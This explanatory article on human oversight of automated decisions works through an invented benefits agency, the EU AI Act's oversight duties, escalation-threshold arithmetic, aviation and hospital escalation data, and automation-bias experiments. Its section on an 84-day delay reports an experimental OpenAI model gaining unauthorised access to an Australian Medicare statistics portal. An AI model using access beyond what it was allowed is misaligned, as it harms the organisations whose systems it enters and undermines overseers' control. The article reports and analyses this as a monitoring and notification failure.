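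Some gaps would remain after this search because no reasonable check would have found the flaw. The agency can still ensure accountability in such a case by deciding in advance who will explain the error to the claimants and arrange their back payments, even if that person did nothing wrong.

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake of blaming someone too quickly. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where people wrongly hold a human responsible who had limited control over the system. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane, according to a column in The Observer. The term is borrowed from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver.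 EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains in its summary that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Suppose a newspaper finds a seriously ill man whose payment the agency stopped. The decision carries the name of a caseworker who had two minutes for the file and could not see which records the model had matched. The agency announces that it has retrained her, but nobody asks who allowed two minutes per file, and the model continues to make 1,200 recommendations a day.

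Overseers without a meaningful choice may not feel responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without such a choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one. The study recommends giving overseers a meaningful choice when the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. It considers limited knowledge and influence less of a problem when oversight is mainly meant to improve performance.

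Organisers can use this by asking each participant, right after an exercise, how much the outcome depended on her. If the caseworker says "hardly at all" but the map lists her as able to overrule, the organisers should find out why. She may be making excuses, or she may have noticed a pseudo-option that the managers missed.

### A commander and a flawed recommendation

It is harder to sympathise with a senior decision-maker than with a caseworker who has two minutes per file. A *Case Study* from an ethics training tool created with Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, describes a hypothetical system that analyses battlefield data and recommends decisions to military commanders. In its worst-case scenario, a commander follows the system's recommendation to launch an urgent strike, but the recommendation is based on flawed data about civilian movements. The strike causes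 excessive casualties and fails to achieve its military objective.

According to the case study, the commander, the developers and the military organisation share responsibility for the civilian deaths. Developers are responsible for the system's accuracy and ethical integrity. The organisation has to train operators, set guidelines and encourage people to question recommendations. The commander remains ultimately accountable for his actions.

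The commander should have to explain the strike, since he could have refused to order it. How much we should blame him depends on what he knew. If his screen warned that the data on civilians were unreliable, he had a reason to delay or ask for more intelligence, and much of the blame is his. If the screen showed a confident recommendation with no warning, and he had no other reason for doubt, putting the blame on him would make him a moral crumple zone. The case study suggests that he might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of its data.

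The organisation is responsible for more than poor training. Part of the system's appeal is that it would free up several staff officers' posts, but those officers might have noticed that the data looked wrong. Unlike the commander, anyone who cut the posts without replacing the checks had time to think about the consequences.

An exercise can help separate these explanations. The organisers could run the same scenario with a dozen commanders and show the warning to half of them. If those who see it usually wait and the others usually strike, the design of the screen matters a great deal. If nearly everyone strikes regardless, time pressure or training is a more likely cause. The benefits agency could run the same test by showing half its caseworkers a note saying that the model often confuses addresses in the two postcodes.

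### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these arrangements compulsory for high-risk systems. Its main articles on oversight put duties on organisations and let them decide what each employee must do. A *provider* develops an AI system or has one developed, and a *deployer*, such as the benefits agency, uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

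- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. An organisation with such a system would need two names in the "accept" column.

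Sterz and colleagues find this list rather loose. It puts a concrete stop button next to a vague demand for understanding, and it names automation bias but not exhaustion or motivation. It also omits the system's input. A caseworker might understand what a fraud score means and still not know that the score was based on the wrong man's records.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.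 It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

These duties closely match the map's columns for pausing, notifying and recording. But the law requires the deployer to suspend use and doesn't specify which employee should do it. If the agency's night shift found a serious risk at 11 p.m., nobody on duty would have the authority to suspend use.

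These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation. The law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services among the Annex III fields, so a model that recommends suspending benefits would probably fall under the earlier date.

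An agency that already uses its model may have longer to comply. For systems in use before the rules apply, the duties generally begin only if someone significantly changes the design after that date, although public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits agency could therefore legally postpone its oversight arrangements for almost four years, during which the model would recommend well over a million suspensions.

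The AI-literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have only had to take measures to support its development, and the European Union explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was especially burdensome for smaller ones.

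An exercise could plausibly count as one of these measures, although the law does not require one. The change to Article 4 does not affect Article 26's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training. A general course on AI may be enough to support literacy, but it won't show that a caseworker can recognise a wrong match.

### The objection that oversight provides cover

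Ben Green thinks that laws like this can make matters worse. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that human oversight does not reliably protect people from harmful algorithms. He also argues that officials who believe a human will catch the errors scrutinise the algorithm less and feel safer adopting it. Oversight policies thus let agencies use flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

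The agency's retrained caseworker is an example. Her presence helped to justify buying the model, and she later took the blame for its error. If the agency had employed no reviewers, someone might have asked sooner whether the model was good enough to use.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they do not want to dismiss oversight before anyone has defined effective oversight. Exercises are a more practical response because they can show when an overseer has no real power. The agency can test in an afternoon whether the "reject" button stops a suspension. If eight caseworkers catch only five of the 32 seeded errors in a decision lab, the director can no longer honestly say that human review makes the model safe.

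This reply accepts much of Green's argument. Sterz and colleagues associate his criticism with a call to gather evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so. An exercise held before the agency adopts a model could provide some of that evidence, while one held three years later may only confirm problems the claimants already know about.

An agency could also use the exercise to make its oversight look more effective than it is, by planting a few obvious errors and stating in its annual report that caseworkers found them. The director can make this harder by announcing beforehand which result would lead him to pause the model. Even then, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because caseworkers who know they are in an exercise may be unusually careful.

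Part of Green's objection would remain even if the caseworkers caught every wrong match, because the agency would still have to justify treating 1,200 people a day as suspects.

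## Setting escalation thresholds that can be tested

The agency's policy tells staff to raise serious concerns with management. Two observers watching a caseworker keep quiet about the two postcodes could disagree about whether she had broken that rule. A rule that she must phone the duty manager whenever ten people on the day's list share a postcode would leave them no room to disagree.

The second rule is an *escalation threshold*, a condition set in advance at which a decision must pass to someone with more authority. If the agency sets the threshold too low, senior staff will spend their time on cases that were fine, and if it sets it too high, they won't learn about faults until the press reports them.

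### When a second look is worth its cost

Suppose a recommendation has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong suspension does harm *L*. If the caseworker accepts it without asking anyone, the expected harm is p × L. If she passes it to a reviewer who catches a share *r* of errors, the expected harm falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the agency pays a cost *C* for the review and the delay. Escalating is the better choice when

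p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + C

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

The threshold is therefore p = C / (r × L). The agency puts the harm of a wrong suspension (L) at 4,000 euros, which covers missed rent, the appeal and the work of restoring the payment. Its reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors (r). A review costs 140 euros (C), including the money that ineligible claimants receive during the delay. The threshold is 140 / (0.7 × 4,000), or 5 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of error, a review prevents 280 euros of expected harm, which is more than it costs. At 2 per cent, it prevents 56 euros, which is less than it costs.

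A real agency would struggle most to set L. Putting a price on a family's missed rent is uncomfortable, especially since the family bears the harm while the agency saves the cost. But if the agency refuses to name a figure, each caseworker sets her own whenever she decides whether a doubt is worth a phone call.

The threshold is also very sensitive to its inputs. For a seriously ill claimant, the agency might put the harm at 20,000 euros, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. If the reviewers approve most of what they see and catch only 10 per cent of errors, the threshold for an ordinary case rises to 35 per cent, and most escalations waste money. The agency can estimate r by seeding errors among the reviewers' cases as well as the caseworkers'. It should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, because the cost of those mistakes belongs in C.

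### A fault that many cases share

The 5 per cent threshold applies to each case separately, which is dangerous when one fault can cause errors in many cases. Suppose someone may have loaded an old address file overnight. If so, 720 of the day's 1,200 suspensions will be wrong and will cause 2.88 million euros of harm. Halting the suspensions for a day would prevent this and cost 30,000 euros, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the fault is above 30,000 / 2,880,000, or about 1 per cent.

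Under the rule for single cases, a caseworker who puts the probability at 2 per cent should not escalate, and neither should colleagues who have the same doubt about their own cases. If they all follow the rule, the agency accepts an expected loss of 57,600 euros to avoid spending 30,000 euros.

The threshold for halting is lower because one halt covers every affected case. Halting costs about 42 euros per wrong suspension it would prevent, while catching one through individual reviews costs at least 200 euros, even if every case the reviewers open is wrong. This advantage depends on the errors having a common cause. If each of the 720 recommendations had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the agency would still expect about 14 wrong suspensions, but halting for a day would achieve little because there would be no faulty file to replace.

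Whoever has the right to halt can also start with a cheaper two-hour hold, which costs 2,500 euros at the same daily rate and gives one person time to open five files picked at random from the list. If the fault is real, 60 per cent of the suspensions are wrong, so the chance that all five files look right is about 1 per cent. Five correct files would reduce the probability of the fault from 2 per cent to roughly 0.02 per cent, and the suspensions could go ahead. At 2,500 euros, a hold is worthwhile even when the probability of the fault is about 0.1 per cent.

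Besides asking whether a recommendation is wrong, caseworkers should ask which other recommendations would be wrong for the same reason.

### Whether the reviewers have time

The formula assumes that a reviewer is free. Suppose the caseworkers escalate sixty cases a day and each case takes twenty minutes to review, which makes twenty hours of work. The agency's three reviewers have six hours each, or eighteen in total, so six cases remain at the end of the first day. After ten working days the backlog is sixty cases, and a new case waits more than a working day for review.

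The simplest remedy is to find two more hours of reviewers' time. That would only match capacity to the average workload, and a queue would still form on a busy day, so the agency also needs some spare capacity.

It could instead cut each review to 18 minutes, which fits 60 cases into 18 hours. But if rushing reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch from 70 to 50 per cent, they will catch fewer errors in 60 rushed reviews than in 54 careful ones.

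Raising the threshold is more honest. The reviewers would take the 54 cases with the highest p × L and leave the other six unreviewed. A senior manager should approve this, because the agency would be accepting errors it had considered worth catching. The agency could also have the model recommend fewer suspensions. If it recommended 1,080 a day, the same rate of escalation would produce 54 cases.

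The worst solution is to let suspensions take effect while the cases wait for review, since the claimant then loses the money anyway. An exercise with three or four escalated cases will not expose this problem, so the organisers should give the reviewers all sixty.

### Triggers a caseworker can see

A caseworker can't observe p, the chance of error, but she can infer it from the model's stated confidence if the model is *calibrated*, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes a set of recommendations with 97 per cent confidence, about 97 per cent of them will be correct, so the chance of error is 3 per cent, safely below the threshold. If 12 per cent of them are wrong, the caseworker should escalate these cases despite the 97 per cent shown on her screen.

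Experienced staff can check calibration by fully investigating a random sample of past recommendations at each level of confidence. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because many people with a good case never appeal. The sample also has to be fairly large. If staff find ten errors in 200 files, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per cent, so the agency still wouldn't know whether the rate was above or below the threshold. Staff also need to repeat the check because a model can lose its calibration within a month. For example, if someone loads the wrong address file, the model can match people to the wrong records with the same confidence as before.

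The agency therefore needs triggers that staff can check without estimating a probability:

| Trigger | Why it matters | Rule at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | An error does more harm | The file mentions a serious illness or an eviction date within 14 days |
| Novelty | Past accuracy is a poor guide | The model began using this type of claim, document or data source less than three months ago |
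| Conflicting evidence | An error is more likely | A document in the file contradicts the model's reason for the suspension |
| Cluster of similar cases | One fault may affect many people | Ten people on the day's list share a postcode |
| Elapsed time | The chance to act may pass | A doubt remains after 15 minutes, or an hour before the suspension takes effect |

These rules are cruder than the formula. A payslip that contradicts the model may be forged, and the model can be wrong about an ordinary case. But an observer can see whether the payslip was in the file and whether the caseworker made the call.

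The number of false alarms depends heavily on the number in the cluster rule. If 1,200 daily recommendations fell at random across 600 postcodes, each postcode would average two a day. A trigger at six people would produce about ten false alarms a day, while a trigger at ten would produce one roughly every five weeks. Real recommendations are less evenly spread, so the agency should test the rule on old lists before adopting it.

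Someone also has to be able to see the cluster. If forty caseworkers share the day's list and forty people on it live in the same postcode, each caseworker may see only one of those people. A simple computer count of the whole list is more reliable than depending on caseworkers to compare notes.

### When nobody answers

A threshold requires the caseworker to escalate but doesn't ensure that anyone responds. The agency therefore needs a time limit for acknowledging the report, shorter than the map's thirty-minute limit for a decision. If the duty manager hasn't acknowledged the report within ten minutes, the caseworker phones the deputy. An automatic "message received" should not count as an acknowledgement, and a manager who replies "I'll look into it" should still have to decide within the thirty minutes.

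The default should be the action that does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. For a suspected common fault, the agency should hold the suspensions, because two hours of needless delay cost 2,500 euros and a missed fault costs 2.88 million. For a single doubtful case, it should keep paying the claimant until a reviewer decides. If the model instead approved emergency payments, holding everything would leave people without money for food, so the better default might be to pay and check later.

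Managers may come to rely on defaults if they find that nobody blames them for a hold they didn't order. The agency should therefore record each default hold as a missed decision and ask what happened. An exercise can easily test this arrangement by having the person playing the duty manager not answer the phone.

### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Even a precise threshold with a clear required action can fail because people ignore it. Airlines require a descending aircraft to be within set limits for speed, flight path and configuration by a certain height before landing. If it isn't, the approach is *unstable*, and airline policy generally requires a *go-around*, in which the crew abandon the landing, climb away and try again.

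Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reviewed the evidence on how well this works for the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. Between 3.5 and 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and in 95 to 97 per cent of those the crew continue to land. Out of a thousand approaches, 35 to 40 are unstable and only one or two of these end in a go-around. The crews continue even though they are trained professionals, have the numbers on the instruments in front of them and are risking their own lives.

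The project also surveyed 2,340 pilots and found that they did not consider the criteria realistic. Managers seemed to take little interest in the problem. Only 19 per cent of those who visited the managers' survey page completed the survey, compared with 34 per cent of pilots, whose survey was longer. Busy managers might leave a survey unfinished for other reasons, but their answers also suggested little awareness of the risk.

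The threshold itself may be part of the problem. Go-arounds can also be dangerous, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis conclude that crews should go around only when continuing the unstable approach is the greater risk. The agency's rule makes the same comparison in euros. They also concede that the Foundation's own guidelines may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low, so some of the pilots who ignored the go-around rule may have been right.

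That does little to excuse a rate above 95 per cent. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice published in August, warns that the number of such landings is rising. In the regulator's data from 2024 and 2025, an unstable approach that a crew continued was 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike. Most such landings still end uneventfully, which the notice says crews and organisations can mistake for evidence that the margin was acceptable. A caseworker who lets a doubtful match through and hears nothing more may draw the same conclusion, particularly if another department handles the complaints.

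Under the notice, the captain still makes the final decision, but going around is the normal outcome. A captain who continues should be able to point to a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous on that occasion. Pressure to keep to the schedule doesn't qualify. The benefits agency could adopt the same approach by requiring caseworkers to give a specific reason whenever they encounter a trigger and don't escalate. "The model is usually right" would not be acceptable. Unlike a rule that makes people justify each override, this would add paperwork when caseworkers decide not to escalate.

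Passing a check once is not enough either. In a sixteen-year study that Blajev and Curtis cite, just over half of the landings in which aircraft ran off the runway followed a fully stable approach. The Civil Aviation Authority wants crews to keep monitoring all the way down. Similarly, a list with no cluster at 9 a.m. may have one by noon if the model keeps adding names.

### Warning scores that nobody acts on

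Hospitals have a similar problem with early-warning scores. Nurses measure a patient's vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and convert abnormal values into points. If the total is high, a doctor or a specialist team should come to the bedside.

*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* covers 765 admissions to an acute respiratory unit. Outside office hours, staff took 35,991 complete sets of observations, and 8,971 of these produced a score of 5 or more. Only 586 of the high scores, or 6.5 per cent, led to an escalation.

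Staff did not necessarily neglect the other 93.5 per cent. One sick patient can have a high score many times in a night when the doctor already knows about it. The researchers also looked for escalations in the case notes, so they would have missed an undocumented conversation. But if a quarter of all observations cross the threshold, staff probably can't respond to them all. They have to decide for themselves which alarms matter, and nobody can predict from the written threshold what will happen. The unit's staff also escalated 101 times when the score was below 5, which was 15 per cent of all escalations. A fixed threshold should never stop a worried member of staff from calling.

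Counting patients instead of observations avoids the repeated scores, but the gap is still large. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, 755 patients on two wards reached a score of 6 or more, but staff notified the rapid response team about 304. Automated notification helped, but after the hospital introduced it, 747 patients reached that score and the team was notified about 365, still fewer than half as many.

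The process can also fail before anyone has a score to act on. *Implementation and evaluation of obstetric early warning systems in tertiary care hospitals*, a study from Nigeria, found that staff had recorded a score at least once in 24 hours for only about half of the women. Of the 307 with a score, 180 needed a doctor's review and 70 received one. The doctor came within the required hour for the 53 whose charts gave the time correctly, so the usual failure was that no doctor came at all. Kolic and colleagues, cited in the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, found that staff had miscalculated the score for 19 per cent of patients and that the clinical response was inadequate in 26 per cent of cases.

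*A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* gives some of the reasons, based on observations of staff at work. Some nurses justified doing nothing by saying a high score was "usual for the patient". Others did not escalate again if the patient remained as abnormal as before. On one ward, by contrast, a coordinator kept a folder with every patient's score and what staff had done about it.

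The agency needs something like that folder. A count of escalations doesn't show when caseworkers should have called but didn't, so the agency should have the computer log each time a case meets a trigger and compare the log with the calls made. Managers can then ask about any gaps between the two, without punishing anyone. If caseworkers ignore one trigger but follow the others, the trigger may be a bad one. If they ignore all of them on Friday afternoons, workload is a more likely explanation.

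### Eighty-four days to report a breach

Thresholds must also specify when to tell people outside the organisation. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

The following dates, in Australian time, come mostly from government emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

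| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email |
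| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the national signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the 84 days from the American date. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know what its model had done, a monitoring failure that no notification rule could have fixed. For the last four weeks, however, OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not.

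OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the wait to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

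Waiting for facts is reasonable when a false alarm would do serious harm, but here an early warning would have meant an email and some embarrassment for OpenAI, and some time spent investigating for Services Australia. Without it, the portal stayed online with a weakness that someone else could have found for more than a month after OpenAI documented the incident. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not written. Under the formula, even a modest probability that the report was correct would have justified sending it in August.

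Services Australia also had delays. The email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that, according to the minister, tended to attract hoaxes. After confirming the vulnerability, the agency rated the incident as low impact. That may have been fair with regard to patients' data, but the incident was the first of its kind in Australia, and an escalation trigger for novel incidents would have sent it to senior officials regardless of impact. When the minister's office asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and containing the problem, much as OpenAI's staff had focused first on the facts.

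A time limit removes much of this discretion. OpenAI's framework for reporting such incidents, published six days after the email, commits the company to publishing an initial notice "as soon as possible" when a case affects a third party, but sets no deadline that it could miss. At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, a claim that an outsider can check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* adds that the company promised immediate notification and regular updates.

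Australia may make such reporting compulsory. In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says immediate reporting will become mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the review recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and doesn't set one.

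Without waiting for a law, the benefits agency could require the duty manager to phone the supplier and the regulator within 24 hours of the first confirmed sign of a shared fault, tell them what she does not yet know, and agree on a time for the next call. To test this, the organisers should give her three wrong matches in the same postcode, no explanation, and an IT specialist who promises a full explanation by Thursday.

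## Whether practice changes how people check, overrule and escalate

A duty manager who has been through that exercise may phone the regulator sooner when a real fault appears. Or she may have learned only that the organisers like early calls. To tell which, researchers have to compare people who have practised with similar people who haven't, and give both groups a wrong output they don't expect. Few experiments do this, and some of the most useful ones used a simulated spacecraft.

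### Being warned of failures and experiencing them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students manage the air supply of a simulated space cabin. The equipment normally ran itself, but valves could leak or block and sensors could fail. When this happened, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

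The students spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose faults by hand and learned to use the aid on another day. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students never saw it fail during training, because it caught all ten faults. For the other half, it missed two of the ten. This second group also kept a list of the faults they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed it with them every twenty minutes so that they would know about both misses.

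The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth, got two more right, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last. The researchers excluded one student who had ignored the instructions, which left 23.

| Result in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
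| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning did little to prepare students for the first missed alarm. By the second, those who had only been warned had experienced a miss themselves, and they did almost as well as the others. The groups were very small (18 per cent is two people out of eleven), but a gap between 80 and 18 per cent is still unlikely to be due to chance.

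Experiencing missed alarms did not seem to help with the false diagnosis, which 17 of the 23 students followed. Both groups had looked at only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses. The apparent lack of benefit is weaker evidence than the result for missed alarms, because a real difference of thirty percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of eleven or twelve.

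However, an earlier experiment supports it. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper used the same kind of simulation and gave some students false diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Students seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

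At the benefits agency, a caseworker who practises only on wrong suspensions may get better at opening the files of people the model has flagged. She may still overlook the letter from a claimant who has moved abroad and whom the model hasn't flagged. The scenario therefore needs both kinds of error, and its writers have to decide when each appears. The agency also needs a separate result for each kind, because students in the spacecraft experiment who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

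### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students that focused on false diagnoses. To take part, students had to pass a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The researchers again warned everyone to cross-check the aid. Half the students then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. After that, the aid was right either five or twenty times in a row before giving a false diagnosis at the end.

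Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20 per cent) followed the final false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (5 per cent). A longer run of correct diagnoses made little difference, as six students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones and five did so after twenty.

One early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their stated trust in the aid. Their stated trust fell sharply but recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses. They kept looking at 97 per cent of the relevant readings for the whole two hours, compared with 92 per cent among students who had not seen a failure. The agency would therefore learn little from a trust questionnaire about whether its caseworkers still open the files.

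Far fewer students followed the false diagnosis than in the 2008 experiment, even among those with no experience of failure. The entry test may be part of the reason, because people who have proved they can diagnose a fault by hand know which readings to look at and what those readings should be. If so, the agency should make sure caseworkers can recognise a wrong match without the model before surprising them with seeded errors.

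The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was false, and asked what the student had just looked at. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened every relevant reading. Four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it.

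Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for any organisation that treats a computer log as proof of human review. The agency's log may show that a caseworker opened the claimant's file, spent forty seconds on it and clicked "accept", even though she did not notice that the date of birth belonged to someone else. An observer can check whether she took in the date of birth by asking her what it was straight after the decision.

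### Whether training can prevent automation bias

A review from the same year, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), sounds much more pessimistic. They wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and found it in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure this.

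The review and the three spacecraft experiments, all of which Manzey worked on, are consistent if "prevented" means that nobody makes the error any more. Two of the eleven students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the next one, and two of the 44 who had seen a false diagnosis still followed another.

The experiments support the narrower claim that noticing one failure makes people less likely to be caught by the same kind of failure over the next hour or two. The review supports the claim that an organisation shouldn't depend on training alone as a safeguard. Neither would justify the agency's director telling his board that the caseworkers were now "trained against automation bias". He could say that they missed fewer wrong matches in a test than before, and give the number they still missed.

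The review also gives a reason to keep caseworkers busy during a decision lab. If complacency comes from competing tasks, people who work on one file at a time in a quiet room will look more vigilant than they are. The students on the simulated spacecraft at least had one competing task, which was to write down a reading every minute.

### Warnings and responsibility

Everyone in the 2008 and 2010 experiments received a warning, so the results can't show whether a warning is better than nothing. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues made that comparison in *Check the box!* (2023). They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated all ten. The researchers built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants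 who didn't meet an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the applicant's academic title.

One group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all relevant information was essential. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

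| Average result | Description only | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of detailed information opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Pages of detailed information opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

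The warned group tended to check more, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the 18 measures. They did not choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group that had read only the description. This could be a problem for organisations that rely on warnings, because people who feel they have been careful may be less inclined to ask for a second opinion.

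Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the task was probably too easy to show much improvement, because every group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Across all groups, participants who looked at more detail chose better. This doesn't show that making people check more would improve their choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

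Telling people they were responsible had no measurable effect on how much they checked, though they reported feeling more responsible. This was unexpected, because Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had found in flight simulations that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that people in any experiment expect to be judged, so the comparison group may have felt responsible too, and a paragraph about data protection law would then have added little. The other is that people do better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for how the decision turns out. This doesn't fit the two experiments very well, because the participants choosing applicants expected questions about their reasoning, while those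 in the flight simulations had to answer for performance and accuracy.

Usually nobody is watching a caseworker work, so real accountability might have more effect there than in a laboratory. But a line in the agency's policy saying that caseworkers "remain responsible" is much closer to the paragraph that made no difference than to the arrangement in the flight simulations. To improve checking through accountability, a manager could pick two of each caseworker's decisions at random every week and ask how she reached them and whether they were correct. None of these experiments tested that, and it would be unfair to caseworkers who have two minutes per file and can't see which records the model matched.

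### Adding a second person

Organisations often ask for a second signature so that a decision doesn't rest on one person's judgement. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in a flight simulation, comparing two-person crews with people working alone. Kupfer and colleagues report that the crews were just as prone to automation bias.

The result is less surprising given what the second person knows. If a caseworker passes on a file she has accepted, her colleague sees both the model's output and the approval of someone he trusts, and he may assume that she checked the date of birth. The EU's rule that two people must *separately* confirm a biometric match is meant to prevent this, but an experiment in which crews made decisions together doesn't show whether separate confirmation works. The agency could test this by hiding the first caseworker's decision from the second in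 half the cases and comparing how many seeded errors get past both people in each half.

In the same flight simulation study, some participants learned what automation bias is and were encouraged to verify the system's output. They did better than both a comparison group and participants who were only prompted to verify. This is some evidence that instructions can help. It also suggests that a trainer should spend a few minutes explaining why people stop checking, ideally just after a caseworker has missed something, instead of adding another "Have you checked the file?" box to the screen.

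### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

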